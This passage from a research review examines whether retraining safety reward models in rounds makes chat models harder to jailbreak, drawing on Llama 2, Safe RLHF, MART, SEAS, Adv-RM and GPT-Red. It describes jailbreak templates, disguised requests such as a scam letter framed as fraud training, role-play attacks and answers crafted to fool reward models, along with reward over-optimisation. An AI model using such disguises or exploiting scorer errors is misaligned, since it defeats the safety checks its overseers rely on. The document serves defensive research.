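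Bai and colleagues attribute the falling accuracy to better answers being harder to tell apart. The reward model's task therefore gets harder each round. An outdated reward model is unlikely to explain the drop, because this one had learned from all three sources.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly rounds to earlier ones, but those policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for these differences, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons from the original model, while the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so newer data helped even when the amount stayed the same. The two policies were also trained on partly different prompts, taken from their own comparisons,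 so the newer prompts may have contributed as well as the newer answers.

But the test covered only helpfulness, and the weekly rounds added no red-team comparisons. About 95% of Anthropic's red-team comparisons came from the original model, so the later reward models had almost no new attacks to learn from. Bai and colleagues measured how often the final policy assigned a higher probability to the better of two answers. For harmlessness comparisons, that rate did not seem to improve during training, which they attributed to the large share of helpfulness prompts.

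### Llama 2's five versions

Meta's rounds covered both safety and helpfulness. Touvron and colleagues report 14 weekly batches of comparisons, which grew from 5,561 to 249,356 comparisons and totaled 1.4 million. As the policy improved, annotators more often rated one answer only negligibly better than the other, or were unsure which was better.

Meta used this data to train five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF. Before training each version, it collected comparisons of the latest model's answers, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it was trained on. Meta added PPO only after the fourth version.

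The third version was worse than earlier ones at rhyming lines in poems. Meta had trained it only on answers from the second version. For later versions, Meta also included the best answers from all previous versions. Touvron and colleagues say this solved the problem, but they give no figures.

A policy could lose a safety skill in the same way. If the second version refuses a certain kind of attack but the third version's training data contains no examples of it, the third version may answer it again. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping old attacks in the data and testing every new version on them.

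To check for over-optimisation, Meta also scored its policies with a more general reward model trained on public data. It saw no divergence between these scores and those from its own reward models, and Touvron and colleagues suggest that the repeated updates may have helped prevent it. This is a plausible guess, but they don't describe a version trained without such updates for comparison.

Judged by Meta's own reward models, the third version already beat ChatGPT in more than half of comparisons on both safety and helpfulness. With GPT-4 as the judge, which should be more neutral, the latest version had a smaller lead but still won more than 60% of comparisons. These results don't separate the benefit of newer data from that of more data, because each version could draw on a larger dataset than the last, and the reward models were still becoming more accurate as the dataset grew.

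### What to carry over between rounds

A developer has to decide what to keep from earlier rounds. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared the options over four rounds, using a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 million or 160 million. They replaced human annotators with a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers make the gold model much larger than the reward models in training to imitate how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

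Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. The table summarises the options and results.

| What carries over | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest batch, a fixed-size sample from all batches, or all batches together | Using all batches worked best |
| Reward models | The latest one, the average or lowest score from all of them, or one with their average weights | Combining small reward models did not clearly beat using the latest one. Larger ones gained more from combining scores |
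| Policy | Restart from the model before RLHF, continue from the latest policy, or start at a point between an earlier starting point and the latest policy | Restarting was the most reliable |

After one round, policies with a KL divergence above about 200 from their starting point fell to negative gold scores. With restarts and new data, the fourth-round policies kept positive scores at that distance, even with a reward model trained only on the latest batch. New comparisons therefore helped without any increase in their number, as in Anthropic's controlled test. Training on all the batches quadrupled the data by the fourth round, which probably explains much of its additional advantage.

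Starting each round from the latest policy was risky. Policies trained this way over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a similar risk in repeated rounds of DPO. If each round measures change from the previous policy, an error learned from noisy labels carries over into the next round's starting point and may grow. Anthropic and Meta avoided building on an over-optimised policy by starting each new version from an earlier model.

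Retraining also creates a feedback loop, because the policy's answers become training data for the reward model that later scores its answers. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses this loop and proposes a penalty that accounts for how sensitive the reward model's parameters are to retraining.

Wolf and colleagues found that most methods improved little after the third round, and that some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The gains might last longer in safety training, because red-teamers can keep finding new attacks. The researchers drew their prompts from a fixed collection of general instructions, so later rounds brought new answers but no new kinds of request. However, the experiments did not test jailbreaks, and the models were tiny by current standards.

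### Where the jailbreak claim comes from

The claim about jailbreaks appears in one sentence of the Llama 2 paper. After collecting a few thousand examples of safe answers, Meta switched entirely to RLHF for safety, which Touvron and colleagues write "may make the model more robust to jailbreak attempts", citing Bai and colleagues. They were comparing RLHF as a whole with learning from written examples, and did not attribute the benefit there to separate reward models or retraining in rounds. Meta's red-teamers found later versions harder to break, with successful prompts per person per hour falling from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7-billion-parameter model, but much else changed between versions.

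The cited paper offers limited support. Its helpfulness-only policies were far easier to red-team than those also trained for harmlessness, which is good evidence that training on safety data helps against human attackers. But Anthropic used only one reward model and included no attacks in the weekly rounds, so the result is not evidence for separate reward models or for retraining on attacks. Bai and colleagues say they studied average behaviour, and they write of the worst case, "We have not addressed this question of robustness here".

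Anthropic examined attacks more closely later that year. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers on models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. At each size, they tested four types:

- a plain language model, given one example conversation
- a prompted model, given 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
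- a rejection-sampling model, which wrote 16 answers to each message and showed the two that a reward model scored as least harmful
- an RLHF policy trained against the same reward model

The crowdworkers didn't know which model they were attacking. They saw two answers to each message and continued from the more harmful one, so they could adapt to the model's replies. At the end, they rated their success from 0 to 4.

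The reward model had learned from earlier attacks on the largest prompted model, so the study resembles a single round, in which people attack one model, a reward model learns from their choices, and people then attack the models that use it. But the study had no second round and no RLHF policy trained without those attacks, so it can't show how much retraining adds.

The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack, though Ganguli and colleagues think the models' evasiveness may explain this. Measured by the reward model's harmlessness score, larger RLHF policies were harder to attack and the largest matched the rejection-sampling model, but the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

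The harmlessness score is the less convincing measure because Anthropic trained the RLHF policies to raise it, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge. But the attackers' ratings were unreliable too. When reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement on the five-point scale was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure.

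The crowdworkers also missed role-play attacks, which Anthropic's own staff found worked on the RLHF model. A reward model retrained on the released dataset would have had no examples of these attacks to learn from.

### The argument in four premises

None of this work tests directly whether retraining a safety reward model makes a chat model harder to jailbreak. For the claim to hold in a form that would be useful to a developer, four premises have to be true:

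1. The safety reward model recognises harm in disguise. It must give a harmful answer a low score even when the request looks legitimate.
2. Retraining the safety reward model lowers the success rate of attacks. The improvement must come from the retraining itself, and not only from other changes in the round, such as a more capable policy.
3. The protection reaches unseen attacks. If the policy learns to refuse only the disguises that red-teamers have already found, an attacker can succeed with a new one.
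4. The gain is not just more refusing. Fewer attacks must succeed without a matching rise in false refusals.

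## Whether the safety model recognises harm in disguise

The safety reward model probably recognises disguised harm more easily than the policy does, because it is given the finished answer, whereas the policy has to predict from the request where its answer will lead. If a user hides a request for a scam letter inside a story about two novelists, the answer still contains a usable scam letter. DeepSeek's V3 showed this gap when it identified most of the harmful answers it had given to jailbreak prompts.

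However, the reward model also reads the prompt, and it usually starts as a copy of a chat model. A pretext that makes the policy treat a request as legitimate may therefore make the reward model treat the answer as appropriate. The reward model can't ignore the prompt, because some answers are harmful only in context. For example, "Yes, you can mix them" is fine if the question is about two paints but could be deadly if it is about two cleaning products.

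### When both models fail

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, sort safety failures by which model makes the mistake. In their method, one language model writes a disguised harmful prompt, a harmful answer and a safe answer. The policy then answers the prompt itself, and a judge rates how harmful its answer is. The reward model scores the two prepared answers. This can reveal three kinds of failure:

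- Only the reward model fails (Type A): it gives the harmful answer a high score, but the policy doesn't write such an answer.
- Only the policy fails (Type B): it writes a harmful answer, but the reward model scores harmful answers to that prompt low.
- Both fail (Type C): the policy writes a harmful answer and the reward model gives it a high score.

Suppose a user claims to train bank staff to spot fraud and asks for a convincing scam letter aimed at pensioners. Before RLHF, the policy writes the letter 10% of the time and refuses otherwise. A refusal scores 1.0, and β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 0.5. If the reward model detects the harm and scores the letter −1.5, the best policy under the RLHF objective writes it less than 0.1% of the time.

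If the pretext leads the reward model to score the letter 1.5, the best policy writes the letter 23% of the time. Another round from this policy with the same reward model would raise that to 45%. Training reinforces the failure because the reward model, the only signal that could correct it, is wrong in the same way.

When only the reward model fails, the damage is small at first. If the policy initially writes the letter once in 10,000 answers, the best policy writes it about three times in 10,000. But the error remains in the reward model and will matter more if a later policy writes such letters more often. Liang and colleagues therefore repair the reward model before training the policy against it.

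### Accuracy on ordinary safety pairs

The safety part of *RewardBench* (2024), a standard test of reward models, checks whether they score a refusal higher when a request is dangerous, and a proper answer higher when a request is harmless but contains similar words. By 2025 the best models scored 95% or more on the whole benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version in which a reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%.

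Malik and colleagues' safety set has 450 prompts. In one, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the correct response is to decline because of the health risks. Malik and colleagues left out categories where people disagree about what a model should do, and checked every example by hand. The 21 highest-ranked reward models chose the correct response for 88.1% to 96.9% of the safety prompts.

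That looks much better than the 64.5% agreement with annotators that Meta reported for its safety reward model, but many of Meta's pairs were close calls, while these examples have a clear right answer. They also have a weakness as a test of judgement, because the right answer is always a refusal and the three wrong ones always comply, so a reward model that simply preferred refusals would do very well.

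A reward model with a high average score can still be weak on some harmful requests. Liang and colleagues' initial reward model scored 93.2% on *RewardBench*'s safety pairs overall, but only 78.7% on DoNotAnswer, one group of harmful requests. After they retrained it on the failures they had found, it scored 94.8% on that group and 97.6% overall. Its accuracy on harmless requests that look dangerous fell from 95.2% to 93.4%, so part of the gain may come from a stronger preference for refusals.

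A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a policy well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same chat model, which averaged 54.1 on a set of general tasks before training. Reward models built from the same family as the policy and trained on similar prompts mostly raised this average to about 60, even when their benchmark scores were mediocre. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was built from a different chat model and raised the average only to 54.5. These tasks did not focus on safety, but the result supports the common practice of building the reward model from the policy's own family. However, that practice may also make both models more likely to fail to recognise the same disguised harm.

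### The same answers behind a disguised prompt

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) came close to directly testing whether a disguised prompt misleads the reward model. They took safety pairs from *RewardBench*, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and placed the request inside one of four jailbreak templates from a public collection. They left both answers unchanged, so any change in a reward model's choice came from the prompt. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

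| Reward model | Parameters | Correct on plain requests | Correct with templates, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 3 billion | 91% | 89–96% |
| GRM | 8 billion | 89% | 39–58% |
| Skywork-Reward | 8 billion | 91% | 87–95% |
| URM | 8 billion | 87% | 75–93% |
| QRM | 8 billion | 82% | 75–97% |
| Skywork-Critic | 8 billion | 91% | 90–96% |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 87% | 32–88% |
| Skywork-Reward | 27 billion | 93% | 79–86% |
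| Skywork-Critic | 70 billion | 92% | 89–98% |
| Self-taught evaluator | 70 billion | 91% | 8–67% |

The ten models score similarly on plain requests, but their accuracy there doesn't predict how well they handle the templates. With the templates, four lost at most four percentage points in the worst case, while three fell below chance. The self-taught evaluator picked the refusal 91% of the time on plain requests but the harmful answer 92% of the time under one template. Training a policy against it on such prompts would reward the policy for complying.

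The good results may overstate how well the models recognise disguised harm. Several models did better with a template than without one, probably because the template itself looks suspicious and makes a refusal seem more appropriate. Wu and colleagues applied the templates only to harmful requests, so a refusal was the right choice in every pair. The templates were also public, so the reward models may have been trained on similar ones. A new disguise that reads like an ordinary request would give the models no such cue to favour a refusal.

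These are also general reward models, which are trained to reward helpful answers as well as safe ones. A dedicated safety reward model is under less training pressure to reward compliance, so it might recognise disguised harm better, but specialisation doesn't guarantee that it will. Meta's safety reward model scored 45% of unsafe test answers above the threshold meant to catch them.

### Changing the wording of the answer

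The argument that answers are easy to judge holds only if harm is visible whatever words surround it. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model in the standard way, then altered its test pairs with paraphrases, typing errors, jailbreak templates and other changes that should not affect which answer is better. Its accuracy on safety pairs fell from 84.6% to 75.3% on average. Paraphrasing alone lowered it by 11.8 points, compared with 5.0 points for ordinary chat. The reward model had probably learned to rely partly on particular phrases, such as the stock wording of a refusal.

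They then trained another version to give an answer y and its paraphrase y′ similar scores:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Here s is the rating the answer should get, and α, set to 10, controls how much a gap between the two scores increases the loss. If the scores differ by 0.2, the second term adds 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 to the loss.

This cut the drop from paraphrasing to 3.9 points and the average drop to 5.8. But the new version was less accurate than the standard one on both the original safety pairs, at 78.9%, and the altered ones, at 73.1%. It was more consistent but no better at recognising harm. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the training data contained no examples specifically about safety. On chat and reasoning, the same method improved accuracy on the altered pairs.

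Other tests altered only the harmful answer. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) added harmless text around harmful answers and tested whether safety judges, language models that decide whether an answer is harmful, still caught them. Every judge missed significantly more harmful answers under at least one kind of change. If a developer used such a judge as the reward, the model being trained could learn to add harmless text instead of removing the harm. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on altered safety pairs from two benchmarks and found that nearly all the models were at high risk of failing.

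Judges also mistake harmless answers for harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes earlier work in which models fooled safety classifiers with deceptive answers that only sounded harmful. If a developer retrains on answers that a judge flags, some of those answers may be harmless.

### Answers written to fool the reward model

All those changes came from a list that somebody wrote in advance. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained an attacker against each reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to make a language model write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The attacker earns:

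attacker's reward = r₁ − λ × r₂, if r₁ > T

Here r₁ is the target's score, r₂ is the other reward model's score, and T is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. An answer that the target doesn't score above T earns less than any answer that it does. The weight λ was between 8 and 12. With λ at 10, an answer that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the other model earns 21, while a good answer that scores 1.5 with both earns −13.5. The method therefore uses disagreement between the two models in place of a human judgement that the answer is bad.

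An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacker's answer above an ordinary one and human evaluators disagreed with that ranking. The evaluators judged 50 pairs of answers for each method. For comparison, Bukharin and colleagues tried replacing words with synonyms, and training a policy against the target for three times longer than was best.

| Target reward model | Parameters | Synonyms | Training for too long | Adv-RM |
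|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | 27 billion | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron | 70 billion | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4 | 340 billion | 18% | 18% | 79% |

The reward models made surprisingly crude errors. Skywork gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model rarely worked on another, so a second reward model would have caught many of them.

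Adv-RM looked for bad answers to general prompts, not harmful answers to disguised requests. It shows that even leading reward models make large errors that an optimiser can find, but it doesn't show how often those errors concern safety. Ordinary policy training searches for such errors less aggressively than Adv-RM does, because it doesn't reward the policy for making two reward models disagree.

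Bukharin and colleagues next added about 1,000 of the attacker's answers to the training data as rejected examples, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies could then train for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. The process took three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF.

However, accuracy on *RewardBench*'s safety pairs stayed about the same, at 85.4% with ordinary training and 85.1% with Adv-RM. Retraining removed the weaknesses the attacker had found but did not make the reward model better at recognising harm in general. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike. Like Anthropic's check with two reward models, the method misses any error that both models share.

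Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, applied a similar idea to safety data from Anthropic's comparisons and BeaverTails. They first trained a policy on reversed preferences to write bad answers. At each step, they picked whichever of the policy's most likely next words the reward model scored highest, which produced bad answers with good scores. They did this for only 5% of the training pairs, labelled the resulting mistakes correctly and trained a new reward model.

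When Pathmanathan and Huang padded test answers or repeated, capitalised or misspelled harmful words, the retrained model's accuracy fell less on average than the original's. It did about as well as before on unaltered pairs. This is better evidence than Adv-RM provides that retraining a safety model on its own mistakes can improve its scoring, but they altered the answers and not the prompts, so they didn't test disguised requests.

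### Larger models, written reasoning and hidden prompts

A larger reward model is not reliably safer. Malik and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes on the same data:

| Starting model | Average over six skills | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8 billion | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 70 billion | 76.1% | 88.4% |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion | 68.2% | 89.8% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion | 72.2% | 86.9% |

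The larger models were better overall but slightly worse on safety. Training data made more difference than size. For the smaller Tulu model, replacing one set of comparisons with another raised safety accuracy from 81.1% to 88.0%. In a family of reward models from the Chinese company Skywork, however, safety accuracy rose with size, from 93.1% at 3 billion parameters to 96.7% at 8 billion. There was no clear relationship between size and robustness to attack. Of the two 70-billion-parameter models that Wu and colleagues tested, one was among the most robust and the other among the least, and Adv-RM fooled a model with 340 billion parameters most of the time.

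The evidence on reasoning before scoring is weaker. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, scored highest of the leading models at maths but lowest at safety, with 88.1%. The safety score may not reflect its judgement, since Malik and colleagues note that providers' filters may have blocked some of the safety requests. They also did not run the same judge with and without written reasoning, as a fair test would require. Reasoning could help a judge recognise a pretext, but it could also give the judge more opportunity to justify accepting one.

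Hiding the prompt from the reward model would have stopped the jailbreak templates from affecting its choices, because the templates change only the prompt. None of these experiments measured how much accuracy is lost by hiding the prompt, and neither did Kim and colleagues, whose moderation classifier reads only the answer.

Wu and colleagues provide an indirect clue. They encoded prompts of all kinds in a simple cipher but left the answers readable. Nine of the ten reward models still chose correctly at least 60% of the time, although most lost between 9 and 26 points. The cipher may have disrupted the models' choices in ways that leaving out the prompt would not, and the test covered much more than safety.

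A developer could also score each answer with and without the prompt and keep the lower score. A pretext in the prompt could then no longer raise the score of an answer that is harmful on its face, and the reward model could still catch answers that are harmful only in context. However, sensitive answers that the context makes legitimate, such as advice on drug doses in a product for hospital staff, would score lower.

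## What repeated rounds have achieved in tests

A safety reward model that recognises disguised harm is useful only if training a chat model with it makes attacks fail more often. Several groups have trained chat models in rounds and recorded large falls in harmful answers. But most of them changed the attack prompts, the chat model and the scorer (the reward model or classifier that judges the answers) at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change produced the gains. Studies that changed the attacks but kept the same scorer, or that compared training with a repaired scorer to training with the original, give better evidence on this.

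### Llama 2's red-team exercises

Meta had more than 350 people red-team Llama 2, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and creative writing. They attacked new versions over several months. Touvron and colleagues report that successful prompts against the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour, or from one about every 33 minutes to one about every two and a quarter hours.

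Unlike a fixed list of prompts, the red-teamers could adapt, and the hours they spent give a rough measure of their effort. But the rate also depends on who attacks and what they ask for. Meta split its red-teamers into groups that each covered one kind of risk or one style of attack, so a different mix of groups could have changed the rate even if the model stayed the same.

Touvron and colleagues also retested each new candidate on the prompts that had worked against the previous version, and on average it resisted 90% of them. This is limited evidence that retraining helped, because Meta used data from the red-team exercises to fine-tune the next models and to train the reward models, so a candidate may have trained on the same prompts. Chat models also answer with some randomness, so if each successful prompt worked only half the time, the old version would resist about half of them on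 a second try without any retraining.

Besides retraining the reward models, Meta used context distillation. The model answered an adversarial prompt with an added instruction to be safe and responsible, then trained on that answer with the instruction removed. Meta kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the model's original answer.

Touvron and colleagues compared two intermediate versions of the chat model, one trained with adversarial prompts during RLHF and one without. The version trained with them got higher safety scores on Meta's test set, and far fewer of its answers scored near zero. Its helpfulness scores on ordinary prompts stayed about the same. Because the versions differed in their training prompts, the result supports training on adversarial prompts but doesn't show whether retraining the reward model helps.

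In the second test, Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness samples fixed and trained six models with between 0% and 100% of its roughly 100,000 safety samples. The average safety score rose with the amount of safety data, and the worst answers gradually disappeared. Meta trained these models without rounds or retraining the reward model, so more safety data can raise the score without either, and Meta's safety data also grew with every real round.

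Meta's own safety reward model scored both tests, so any kind of harm it failed to detect would look like an improvement. The number of successful attacks red-teamers found per hour doesn't have this problem, but it can't show how much each cause contributed to the change.

### Rounds that renewed everything

Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45% for the final model. In direct comparisons judged by people, the final model gained 238 Elo points for harmlessness. On the usual chess scale, that means people would judge its answer more harmless than Alpaca-7B's about 80% of the time.

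In each round, Dai and colleagues collected new answers and labels and retrained the helpfulness reward model, the cost model and the policy. The first round's safety prompts came mainly from public datasets. By the second round the policy handled most of those prompts safely, which left little to learn from them. Researchers therefore began red-teaming the policy and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. Dai and colleagues credit this red-teaming with making the later policies more harmless. By the third round they considered the policy safe enough that training mostly maintained its harmlessness while improving its helpfulness.

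The cost models' accuracy is weak evidence of what retraining them added, because each model was tested on data from its own round, and the later data were probably harder. The models ranked between 74% and 76% of test pairs correctly in all three rounds. The share of answers they put on the correct side of zero was about 10 percentage points lower in the later two rounds than in the first. Dai and colleagues would have had to run the first cost model on the third round's data to find out how outdated it had become.

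The researchers trained one more cost model on a balanced mixture of data from all three rounds, but they used it only to evaluate policies. Training Alpaca-7B once against that model, on all the prompts, would have shown how much the division into rounds mattered. They point out that they couldn't have started this way, because they needed the intermediate policies to find the new attacks.

The fall to 2.45% also comes from a fairly easy test. The evaluation prompts included some written for the 14 categories of harm, some from public datasets, and 10% of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. The red-teaming prompts came from the same exercises as the training attacks, and nobody adapted them to the final model, so they test resistance to familiar attacks.

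A more recent method, *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), retrains the scorer without human labels. It trains three models in turn: an attacker that disguises harmful requests, a defender that answers them and an evaluator that judges the answers. The defender earns 1 for a safe and helpful answer, 0 for a plain refusal and −1 for a harmful answer. The evaluator learns from the exchanges between the other two, which several other models label by majority vote.

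After ten iterations, the attack success rate against the 14-billion-parameter defender had fallen from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests, and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024, a broader safety benchmark. The evaluator's accuracy also rose steadily. Tan and colleagues argue that a fixed evaluator can't provide reliable safety training for long, because judgements of harm depend so much on context. The argument is reasonable, but their main results compare each defender with its own starting point, not with a defender trained under a fixed evaluator, so they don't show how much of the gain came from improving the evaluator.

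### New attacks, same reward models

Meta ran an experiment close to the missing control. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) kept Llama 2's two finished reward models unchanged for four rounds while the attacks and the policy changed. The experiment started with an older 65-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions but without dedicated safety training.

Each round of MART had four steps:

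1. An attacker model wrote new prompts that resembled its earlier successes.
2. The policy answered them.
3. The safety and helpfulness reward models scored the answers.
4. The researchers fine-tuned the policy on its own answers that passed both thresholds, and fine-tuned the attacker on the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers.

The table gives the share of answers that the safety reward model scored as unsafe. The first row uses prompts from the same collection as the training seeds, the second uses Anthropic's red-team prompts, and the third uses the attacker's latest prompts.

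| Test prompts | Before MART | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's held-out prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

A policy can become much safer over several rounds without retraining either reward model. However, Ge and colleagues varied the training method across rounds, adding context distillation in the first and sampling several answers per prompt in the last. They also tried an attacker that wrote prompts from examples but never learned from its successes. It found the fewest weaknesses of the attackers they compared, and training on its prompts improved the policy least. With the same reward models, updating the attacker made a clear difference to the policy's safety.

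Ge and colleagues report that MART reduced the rate of unsafe answers on Meta's held-out prompts by 84.7% according to the safety reward model, but by only 53.7% according to human judges, from 17.2% to 8.0%. The reward model flagged more answers than people did before training and fewer afterwards. This looks like over-optimisation against a reward model that nobody had updated.

Another possible explanation is that the reward model misses more of the subtle failures that remain in a fairly safe model. On the same prompts, it flagged 2.9% of ChatGPT's answers while people flagged 5.7%, although ChatGPT had not trained against Meta's reward model. The same was true of GPT-4, with almost identical figures. Either way, an unchanged reward model leaves some harmful answers undetected, and MART would never have used them to improve the attacker. Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because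 the attacker was finding too few failures to train on.

*SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also kept the scorer fixed, but used a public safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, instead of reward models. The policy and the attacker both began as Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the attacker wrote five prompts for each of 5,000 seeds, and the policy answered every prompt five times. *SEAS* then used DPO to train the policy to prefer its safe answers over its unsafe ones, and the attacker to prefer prompts that had worked over those that had failed. Each round trained the policy on only 2,000 safety pairs, mixed with general data.

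On the researchers' own test prompts, the attack success rate fell from 62.2% to 7.0%. Training on the general data alone left it at 65.1%, so the safety pairs must account for the fall. Diao and colleagues also pitted every version of the attacker against every version of the policy:

| Attacker | Initial policy | Policy after round 1 | Policy after round 2 | Policy after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
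| Initial | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The final policy looks almost secure against the initial attacker, but it gives unsafe answers to the newest attacker 74% of the time. That is a higher rate than the initial policy had against the initial attacker. Each round trained the policy to resist attacks it had already encountered, while the attacker improved at least as fast.

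An attack counted as a success only if the classifier, Llama Guard 2, flagged the answer as unsafe, so another round with the same classifier could have trained the policy on every failure in the table. Some of these failures may be false alarms, since the attacker learned to produce whatever the classifier flagged, and the table leaves out any harm the classifier missed. But the table still shows that a policy can remain very easy to attack even when the classifier detects its failures, because the policy hasn't yet trained on the attacks that cause them.

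Diao and colleagues also found that training in rounds worked much better than a single pass over the same data, with the same scorer in both cases. When they trained the initial policy on all three rounds' data in one pass, with the same settings, its attack success rate was 26.8% on their own prompts, compared with 7.0% for the policy trained in rounds. On Anthropic's red-team prompts, the rates were 11.3% and 2.5%.

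Diao and colleagues think each round helped by giving the next a better starting policy. The training method may also explain part of the gap between three rounds and a single pass. DPO limits how far a policy moves from a reference model, and SEAS used the previous round's policy as the reference, so three rounds let the policy move further in total than one pass did. A looser limit in the single pass might have closed some of the gap.

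The choice of training method mattered at least as much. When the researchers fine-tuned the initial policy on only the safe answers from the first round's data, the attack success rate was 67.9%. With DPO, which also uses the unsafe answers, it was 21.4%. A developer who switched methods between rounds, as Meta did when it added PPO, could easily attribute an improvement to the wrong change.

### Attackers and defenders that train together

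MART and SEAS finish one batch of attacks before updating the policy, whereas in self-play the attacker and defender learn continuously from each other. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), one language model plays both roles, and a separate reward model or classifier determines the winner. The attacker rewrites both harmful and harmless requests, and it can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless one.

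One comparison kept the scoring the same and changed the attacks. Some models trained against a fixed set of attack data, and others against an attacker that evolved during training. The second group was substantially more robust across 14 safety benchmarks. Attackers that trained against a fixed defender tended to repeat a few themes, while the attacks from those that trained against a changing defender were 17.8% more diverse.

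Liu and colleagues prove that if this game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the defender answers every prompt safely. The proof assumes that a refusal always scores zero and that harmful answers score below zero, so the defender can always get at least zero by refusing everything. If some prompt still made the equilibrium defender score below zero, the attacker would gain by using that prompt, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

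In this result, "safely" means safe according to the scorer. If the scorer rates a disguised harmful answer 0.5, the defender can give that answer at equilibrium and the proof still holds. Better attacks can bring a policy closer to perfect play against its scorer, but they can't correct the scorer's mistakes. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that real training never quite reaches equilibrium.

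OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that began as GPT-5.5 and trained against a varied group of defender models. Its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. The attacker can try an attack on the defender, see the response and revise the attack before submitting a final version.

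In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its attacks on the defender, and a model that learned during self-play. The defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests. The researchers had first tried self-play with a single defender, but the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks.

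OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on the finished model succeeded in scenarios from a public red-teaming competition. On one difficult family of attacks, the share resisted rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 is a later and more capable model, so training on GPT-Red's attacks may not explain the whole difference. In another test, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on only the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It resisted more than half of the attacks in that test and in others that kept whole datasets or types of task out of training.

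These results are mainly about prompt injection, which is often easier to score than jailbreaking. A simple program can often check whether an injection worked, for instance by looking for a secret number in the model's output, and that check doesn't go out of date as the policy's style changes. Scoring a jailbreak requires a judgement about harm, for which GPT-Red's training used written rubrics that measure how close an answer comes to the most harmful one possible. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red has had less training on such jailbreaks. GPT-Red's success is strong evidence for renewing attacks when the scoring is reliable, but it provides little evidence about how long a learned safety reward model stays reliable.

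### Repairing the reward model first

ARES comes closest to isolating the reward model's effect. Liang and colleagues started with a small chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, and a general reward model with 4 billion parameters, and trained the chat model for helpfulness with ordinary RLHF. Their attacker then built disguised requests by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. It used a combination more often after that combination had exposed a failure in the chat model, the reward model or both.

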